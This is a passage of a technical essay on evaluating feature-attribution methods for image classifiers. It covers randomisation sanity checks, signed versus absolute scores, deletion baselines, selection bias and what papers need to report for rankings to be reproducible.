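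For IG and gradient times input, the signed correlation reached zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation failed both with and without absolute values, and *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* later found the same result on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so ignoring the sign does not explain every failure. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's map by that of Guided Backpropagation, so its failure may not be separate evidence. In the NIPS reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps in the submitted version looked identical pixel for pixel.

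By then the two sides largely agreed about the cause. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied inputs by random vectors and concluded that the input dominates the product, especially in images with many zeros. Another reviewer thought the underlying fault was treating black as special, which makes some sense for MNIST, where black means no ink, but not for photographs.

Adebayo and colleagues also found similar IG maps on ImageNet with two other measures, even though they computed these without taking absolute values. One compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a map. The software they used treats opposite directions as the same, so this measure itself discards much of the sign information. Reversing every sign in a map, for example, leaves its HOG description unchanged.

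The other measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches. It responds to a change of sign, but it treats two patches with scores close to zero as an almost perfect match, so large empty areas can keep the result high. Grad-CAM passed the test overall, yet it was among the methods with the highest SSIM, as was Guided Backpropagation. The choice of similarity measure can therefore matter as much as the choice between signed and absolute scores.

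### When the sizes should stay similar

A map may also stay similar because the network has not changed as much as the test assumes. Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that when only the top layers are random, the lower layers still compute what they learned in training. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, and a correct map gives the grass a score near zero before and after randomisation.

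The lower layers also preserve the sizes of larger scores. Let $a_i \ge 0$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in the last trained layer and $w_i$ a random weight above it. The neuron's contribution to the next layer has the size

$$|w_i a_i| = |w_i|\,a_i$$

The weight is as likely to be negative as positive, and so is the contribution. The contribution's size still depends on the activation, just as it depends on brightness in IG. Binder and colleagues consider two groups with equally many neurons, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. They calculate that the chance of the weak group's total exceeding a positive total from the strong group is at most about 3 per cent.

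Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class logits strongly correlated with their old values, so an accurate map should not have changed greatly, and the map barely changed.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is particularly misleading with absolute scores, because these hide the sign reversals that randomisation causes. Their argument is weaker once every layer is random, since no learned features remain to justify the similarity. Even then, IG still multiplies by the input, so its absolute correlation on MNIST cannot fall much further.

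### Noise and normalisation

Signed scores have a weakness of their own in this test, because a method that returned fresh random noise for every network would get the best possible result. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise on 50 photographs and found an average correlation within 0.001 of zero, both with and without absolute values. IG's signed correlation of zero therefore shows that its scores depend on the weights, but not that they describe the trained network correctly.

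Binder and colleagues prove a similar result for SSIM, which may help to explain a conflict between two of their tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG in the test that randomised the network, but clearly better in the test that covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches. They advise using the randomisation test only to detect whether a method responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

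*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) criticises the test for taking absolute values and for rescaling each map by its lowest and highest scores. These extremes vary greatly between methods, and one unusual pixel can determine the scale of the whole map. The paper recommends dividing the scores by the square root of the average squared score instead, which preserves the signs and the position of zero. Neither kind of rescaling affects a rank correlation, but both can affect SSIM.

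They also propose two new versions of the test. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. This made gradient-based methods look considerably more similar after randomisation, which suggests that noise had flattered them. The second compares the entropy of the scores' histogram before and after full randomisation, on the assumption that the scores of a random network should be more disordered:

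$$\frac{H(\text{random}) - H(\text{trained})}{H(\text{trained})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. Hedström and colleagues see an advantage in the histogram keeping the signs. However, reversing every sign only mirrors the histogram, and moving the scores to different pixels leaves it unchanged, so neither would change the entropy. No method was consistently best across their networks and datasets.

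### Absolute scores in recent tests

Researchers still run the test on absolute scores. *Playing the network backward* does so because the original and randomised maps may have different sign conventions. This reason is weak for IG. A positive IG score means a higher output than at the baseline whatever the weights are, so a reversed sign is a real change in the explanation. With all weights random, part of any remaining correlation may come from the image, so the fair comparison would be with the correlation obtained from input times random numbers instead of with zero.

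A test can also take the absolute value after comparing the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports an "absolute rank correlation", which could mean the correlation of absolute scores or the absolute value of the correlation. In the second case, a map with every sign reversed would score 1 instead of −1 and count as unchanged.

Non-negative maps can look similar by some measures even when their rankings are unrelated. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an image classifier that produces its own non-negative map and measured the cosine similarity between the maps from before and after. This measure multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the maps' overall magnitudes. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, but the rank correlation between patches became negative. The two maps shared 10.9 per cent of their top tenth of patches, compared with 10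 per cent expected by chance.

The cosine is high because no product of two non-negative scores can be negative, so nothing cancels. For two independent maps of Gaussian noise, the expected cosine is about 0 with signed scores, but with absolute scores it is

$$\frac{(\text{average of } |z|)^2}{\text{average of } z^2} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. IG had a cosine of 0.628 after full randomisation in the same experiment. If its scores were absolute and roughly Gaussian, that would mean no similarity at all. This effect needs neither black pixels nor a shared input factor.

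A high rank correlation after randomisation can still reveal a real fault in an explanation method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 for one method, SplitLRP. The paper acknowledges Binder and colleagues' criticisms of the test and treats it as one diagnostic among several.

### What a viewer sees

The signed correlation compares attribution scores, which people usually view as a picture. Adebayo and colleagues showed IG maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, whose outline was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of the network. Anyone who saw only the absolute map could take it for an explanation from a working classifier. The high absolute correlation is a fair warning to that viewer, even though the underlying scores have changed.

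Signed attribution maps show more of the change when a network is randomised. Sundararajan and Taly displayed positive and negative scores separately and found that parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as they randomised the network. Whole strokes stood out in the trained network's maps, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed.

The outline may mislead a viewer even when the map shows the signs. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples. The IG maps changed, particularly in their signs, but the digits remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

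Rescaling each map separately also hides changes in the size of its scores. As Sundararajan and Taly randomised the network, the sum of the IG scores approached zero. Completeness requires this when the output at the image approaches the output at the baseline. They stretched every map to the full range of brightness in their pictures, so a map of tiny scores could look as strong as the original. Using one scale for all the maps would show whether the individual scores had shrunk or had only cancelled in the sum. A rank correlation cannot detect shrinkage, even with signed scores.

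Neither side tested what viewers conclude from the pictures. One of the NIPS reviewers asked how anyone could be confident that users would draw the right conclusions, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that this needed more work. An experiment could show people IG maps from trained and random networks, in absolute or signed form, and ask which network produced each one. If people could tell the networks apart with signed maps but only guess with absolute ones, the problem would be the display. If they could only guess with either form, the numerical difference between the signed maps would be of little use to people who rely on the pictures.

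## Arguments for absolute, signed and per-method scoring

A researcher ranking attribution methods can use absolute scores for all methods, signed scores for all methods, one form for each family of methods, or a form chosen based on the question the benchmark is meant to answer. Each option has a reasonable argument for it, and the choice can change which method ranks first.

### Absolute scores for every method

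One argument for using absolute scores is that a feature matters if it moves the output in either direction. Ya and colleagues gave this reason for using absolute gradients in their backdoor benchmark. Another is that absolute scores are available from every method, whereas some methods return no negative scores.

Evidence against a class is relevant when the user asks how sensitive the output is or why a class lost, but not when the user asks which features support the winning answer. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" with a logit of 5, ahead of "dog" with 4. One feature contributes 2 to the cat logit and another contributes −2. Removing the first lowers the cat logit to 3 and changes the answer to "dog", while removing the second raises it to 7 and leaves the answer the same. Both features have an absolute score of 2, but only the first was needed for the answer. If the cat logit had been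 3 and the answer "dog", the second feature would explain why the answer wasn't "cat".

The rule also treats methods less equally than it seems to. RISE scores a feature by the average output over random masks that leave the feature visible. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and a constant $\beta$, *Back to the Baseline* derives the score

$$s_i = \beta + \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j x_j w_j + x_i w_i\Big)$$

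In the four-feature model $f = 3a - 2b + 0.5c + d$, RISE assigns scores of 2.75 to $a$, 0.25 to $b$, 1.5 to $c$ and 1.75 to $d$. All four are positive, so taking absolute values doesn't change their order, $a, d, c, b$. Absolute IG scores give the order $a, b, d, c$. When a benchmark sets the features to zero in these orders, the output averages −1 for RISE and 0.375 for absolute IG, so RISE wins because lower is better. With signed scores the two methods would tie, because their scores differ only by a constant and a positive factor and so give the same order.

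Applying the same absolute-value rule to every method prevents anyone from adjusting it after seeing the results. This is a better defence of the rule than the argument that removing signs does little harm because they are often unreliable on large networks. That argument holds for methods with weak signed scores, but on IDSDS, taking the absolute value halved the score of the leading method, IG-U.

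### Signed scores for every method

The argument for signed scores assumes that researchers should judge a method by the quantity it defines. Taking the absolute value of an IG map breaks completeness, so a poor result for the absolute map applies to a different method.

This is a good argument for keeping IG's scores signed, but it doesn't justify signed scores for every method. Judging each method by its definition means using its published form, which is the absolute score for saliency maps and the positive part of the score for Grad-CAM.

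Taken literally, the premise would also make some tests trivial. The plain gradient is defined as the effect of a very small increase in a pixel's value, so on any smooth function it would score almost perfectly in a benchmark that made such increases, whether or not the map helped anyone understand the prediction. A useful benchmark compares methods with a quantity outside their definitions, such as the drop in output when a patch is removed.

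The plain gradient is at a disadvantage in such a comparison because its sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score, while a deletion may darken the pixel. Supporters of signed scores can argue that the gradient deserves its low rank when a user wants to know which pixels support a class, because its sign doesn't show this. That argument is fair for someone who would use the signed map as it is, but less fair for someone who would take absolute values first, as Simonyan and colleagues did.

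### A rule for each family

In BackX, Yang and colleagues use absolute scores for gradient-based methods and signed scores for the rest, because a minus sign means something different in each family. Taking absolute values can remove a sign that only reflects brightness from a gradient-based map, but in a map from another method it can remove the sign that marks evidence against the class.

A comparison can be fair even if it treats methods differently, as long as each treatment follows from what the method's scores mean and not from which method someone wants to do well. For example, taking the absolute value of a gradient is justified if the reason is that the direction of brightness is irrelevant to the class, but not if the reason is that it improves the result. Both reasons can lead to the same rule, so it matters whether the researchers gave theirs before they saw the results.

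The conclusion also has to be about the method together with the form of its scores. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, make a parallel argument about networks. They fine-tuned three classifiers of chest X-rays and measured the overlap between each one's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning. InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699) but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 against 0.690). They conclude that calling a network's explanations stable requires naming the attribution method. By the same reasoning, a ranking made under a family rule applies to the plain gradient with absolute scores, not to the plain gradient in general.

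A more serious difficulty is that methods in the same family can behave differently. On IDSDS, IG did better with signed scores and its noise-averaged version with absolute ones. Even within LRP, the signs can depend on the settings. In the version that *Playing the network backward* analyses, a parameter $\alpha$ weights the positive contributions to each neuron and $\beta$ the negative ones. The map of a positive output has no negative scores when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, but can have many when $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Grouping methods by what their signs mean, instead of by how they are computed, would solve this problem, but it requires a separate argument for each method and setting.

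### A rule fixed by the benchmark's question

Every benchmark measures something, and the scores can take the form that predicts it:

| Question | What the benchmark measures | Matching form |
|---|---|---|
| Which features support the class? | Drop in the output | Signed |
| Which features affect the output at all? | Size of the change in output | Absolute |
| Where is the evidence for the class? | Share of the evidence in a marked region | Positive part |
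| Which features help a new network learn the class? | Accuracy after retraining | Not determined |

The last row has no matching form because a pixel that counts against a class can still help to identify it, as the Sign issue shows. An absolute score does not measure that information either. Quantus' *User guidelines* support the general approach, stating that the right metric depends on the type of explanation, the task and the data.

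The plain gradient also fits this rule poorly. As in BackX, it can predict a drop in output only after it is multiplied by the amount the deletion changes the pixel's value. The product is gradient times input with a different zero point, so the benchmark would test a different method. A researcher could instead enter the absolute gradient in the benchmark and state that it can predict only the size of a drop.

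The rule can also select the form that performs worse. In incremental deletion, a faster fall in the output counts as a better result, so the rule selects signed scores, but absolute scores did better on this test with a fixed map. In that case, the poor result for signed scores is a finding about the methods, and switching to absolute scores would hide that finding by raising the numbers.

### The advantage of having two forms

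Suppose the signed and absolute forms of a method are equally good, and each measured result contains independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers report only the better result, it exceeds the true value on average by

$$E[\max(Z_1, Z_2)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two noise values. A method that has only one form, such as Grad-CAM with its final ReLU, gets no such bonus. If it is exactly as good as its two-form rival, the rival still comes out ahead two times in three.

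The bonus is smaller if the two results share some of their noise, which is likely when they come from the same network and images. For a correlation of $\rho$, it is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$. Choosing one form for a whole family also reduces it, because the noise of several methods partly averages out:

| Choice | Average excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Better of two forms, independent noise | 0.56 |
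| Better of two forms, correlation of 0.8 | 0.25 |
| One form for a family of three methods, independent noise | 0.33 |
| One form for a family of four methods, independent noise | 0.28 |
| Best of ten forms, independent noise | 1.54 |

The last row is an upper limit for a case like CLEVR-XAI, where Arras and colleagues tried ten ways to combine the colour channels. All ten use the same gradients, so the real excess must be smaller.

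Reporting the better of the absolute and signed results does little harm when one form is clearly better. If the true gap between the forms is 2 standard deviations, this overstates the better form's score by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The overstatement is also small when the noise is small, as with IDSDS, whose rankings barely changed between training runs.

Someone could publish InceptionV3's overlap of 0.777 and leave out the 0.643, a practice related to what Elangovan and Ting call "benchmark gaming". The choice of metric gives even more room for selective reporting than the choice of form. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues ranked 17 methods with 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. On images, 11 of the metrics were meant to measure faithfulness to the model. Across these 11, IG ranked from 1st to 13th and gradient times input from 3rd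 to 15th.

Researchers can avoid the bonus by choosing the absolute or signed form on one set of images and reporting results on another. Making the choice on a separate network as well removes noise from a particular training run, but a choice made on one network may not suit another. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings of eight methods and found strong agreement between networks in only 2 of 18 comparisons, and between datasets in 5 of 18. Klein and colleagues found only small differences between networks and between datasets, except for CAM-based methods and LRP. The findings may differ because Klein and colleagues averaged over many metrics, while Duan and colleagues looked at individual removal tests.

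Listing both forms as separate entries, as Hesse and colleagues did, also avoids selection bias in each published number, but it gives a method with two entries more chances to rank first than a method with one. Among nine equally good methods with independent noise, one with two entries would win 20 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Readers can at least see both numbers and apply whichever rule they prefer.

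### What the software does

Many researchers copy their treatment of the sign from example code. Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started* computes saliency and IG maps with Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods. It turns on Captum's absolute-value option for saliency but keeps the signs for IG. It then sums the colour channels of both maps and rescales the results.

This is a per-method rule, and it takes the absolute value before summing the channels. A pixel with channel scores of 5, −4 and 0 would get 9 in the saliency map but 1 in the IG map. In another tutorial, Quantus lets the user turn absolute values on or off for saliency maps, and again sums the channels afterwards.

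Quantus has a second absolute-value option in its metrics. Faithfulness Correlation, for example, replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the scores of those pixels. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* runs this metric with the option off, replacing sets of 224 pixels with black. Keeping the scores' signs suits this metric because the change in output is also signed. The software also prints a warning that normalising scores or taking absolute values "may destroy or skew information in the explanation". The same warning appears in *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis*, which examines how much the metric's results depend on its settings.

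The order of rescaling and taking absolute values matters. If the scores 3, −2, 0.5 and 1 are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they become 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.6. Taking absolute values then changes nothing, so the features keep their signed order. Researchers could therefore truthfully report that they used absolute scores and still have ranked the features by signed score. Another kind of rescaling divides the positive scores by the highest score and the negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. This turns 3 and −2 into 1 and −1, so features $a$ and $b$ tie once absolute values are taken.

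### What large comparisons say they do

In LATEC, Klein and colleagues consider "only positive attribution". Their reasons are that CAM-based methods return only positive scores and that attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer weights each part of its input, have no sign. They adapted all their methods accordingly, but they do not say how they made the other scores non-negative. At least three procedures would do so:

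| Procedure | a | b | c | d | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative scores to zero | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | a, d, c, b |
| Take absolute values | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | a, b, d, c |
| Stretch the scores to 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | a, d, c, b |

The wording fits the first procedure best. But for CAM-based methods on transformers, the paper describes using absolute activations because the maps would otherwise often be empty. If the plain gradient lost its negative scores, it also lost every pixel that supports the class by being dark. The plain gradient's average faithfulness rank on images was 10.7 out of 17, and readers can't tell from the paper how much of that is due to the missing pixels.

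The procedure affects even LATEC metrics that take absolute values themselves. One of them, Effective Complexity, counts the scores whose size exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would count three features in the example whether the scores were signed or absolute, but only two after negative scores were set to zero.

Duan and colleagues built a benchmark called Meta-Rank from 26 combinations of dataset, network and order of removal. Some combinations remove the highest-scoring pixels first, and others the lowest. Meta-Rank gives each method a score $\kappa$ so that, as nearly as possible,

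$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

where $P$ is the share of combinations in which method $p$ beats method $q$. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by IG with 2.07, DeepLIFT with 1.08 and saliency maps with −0.05.

The paper's main text does not state whether the scores were signed or absolute. This choice could affect the results for both orders of removal. When the lowest-scoring features are removed first, a high output is good. In the four-feature model, that output averages 2.875 with signed scores and 1.5 with absolute ones. The gap between the top two methods is also narrow. A difference of 0.25 in $\kappa$ corresponds to winning about 56 per cent of the combinations, or 15 of the 26, so two reversals would roughly remove the lead.

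*Playing the network backward* writes the plain gradient as the difference between two non-negative quantities, so its scores are signed by construction. It also gives a reason for switching to absolute values in its randomisation test. The decomposition shows that an absolute score does not measure a pixel's total influence, which is the sum of the two quantities. If they are 5 and 4, the signed and absolute scores are both 1, but the total influence is 9.

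### The deletion baseline as a second confounder

A deletion benchmark also has to replace the pixels it removes, and the choice of replacement can interact with the choice between signed and absolute scores. *Back to the Baseline* compared 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, a single colour, local averages and shuffled pixels, on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50. The ranking of the methods under deletion depended heavily on the replacement.

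Insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, gave steadier rankings. However, about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, so the stability may reflect how the network handles such images. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score did not remove the dependence on the replacement either. The paper proposes a replacement image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. This removed information with less distortion than the other replacements, but it must be computed separately for every network.

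The paper also gives two proofs for linear models. If the benchmark replaces features with zero, gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible order. If it instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the proof concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

The proof of the second result is right that the order depends only on the weights, but it has the direction reversed. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature changes the output by $w_i/2$ on average, which is an increase when the weight is positive. The output therefore falls fastest when the benchmark starts with the lowest gradient. Ranking features by signed gradient, highest first, gives the worst order. In the four-feature model, the average output is 4.25 in that order and about 2.31 when the lowest gradient goes first.

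| Replacement | Average change in output | Best order for a fast fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $-x_i w_i$ | Highest gradient times input first |
| Add noise from 0 to 1 | $+w_i/2$ | Lowest gradient first |
| Subtract noise from 0 to 1 | $-w_i/2$ | Highest gradient first |
| Add noise from −1 to 1 | 0 | None on average |

In the last row, the absolute gradient still predicts the typical size of the change, so it is the right score for a benchmark that measures size. No score helps with a benchmark that measures the average fall.

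In the second row, absolute gradients give an average output of 3.56, which is better than the 4.25 for signed gradients. A researcher might conclude from this that the sign carries no information, when it is perfectly informative but reversed for that replacement. Separating the two confounders would require testing both forms of every method with each replacement. *Back to the Baseline* used the default settings of its software library for all attribution methods, so its results do not include this comparison.

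### What a paper needs to report

A reader can reproduce a ranking only if the paper states every step between the model and the sorted list:

- the output being explained, as a logit or a probability, and the class;
- the settings that affect the sign, such as IG's baseline, LRP's parameters and whether Grad-CAM keeps its ReLU;
- the formula for the final scores, with the order in which the software sums channels, noisy copies or pixels, rescales the map and removes the sign;
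- the order of removal, the replacement values and the treatment of ties;
- whether the benchmark's target is a signed change or the size of a change;
- who or what determined the form of the scores, on which data, and the results for the forms not chosen.

The label "absolute Integrated Gradients" leaves too much about the scoring unspecified. A description that leaves little to guess would be "Integrated Gradients for the logit of the predicted class, black baseline, signed scores summed over the colour channels and then over each patch, absolute value last, no rescaling".

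Publishing the maps also helps. Klein and colleagues released 326,790 maps and 378,000 metric scores, and they warn against storing the maps at lower precision, because rounding to 32 bits turned some of them into zeros. It would be best to store the maps before any step removes the sign, because one can compute the absolute scores or the positive part from a signed map but can't recover the signs from either.
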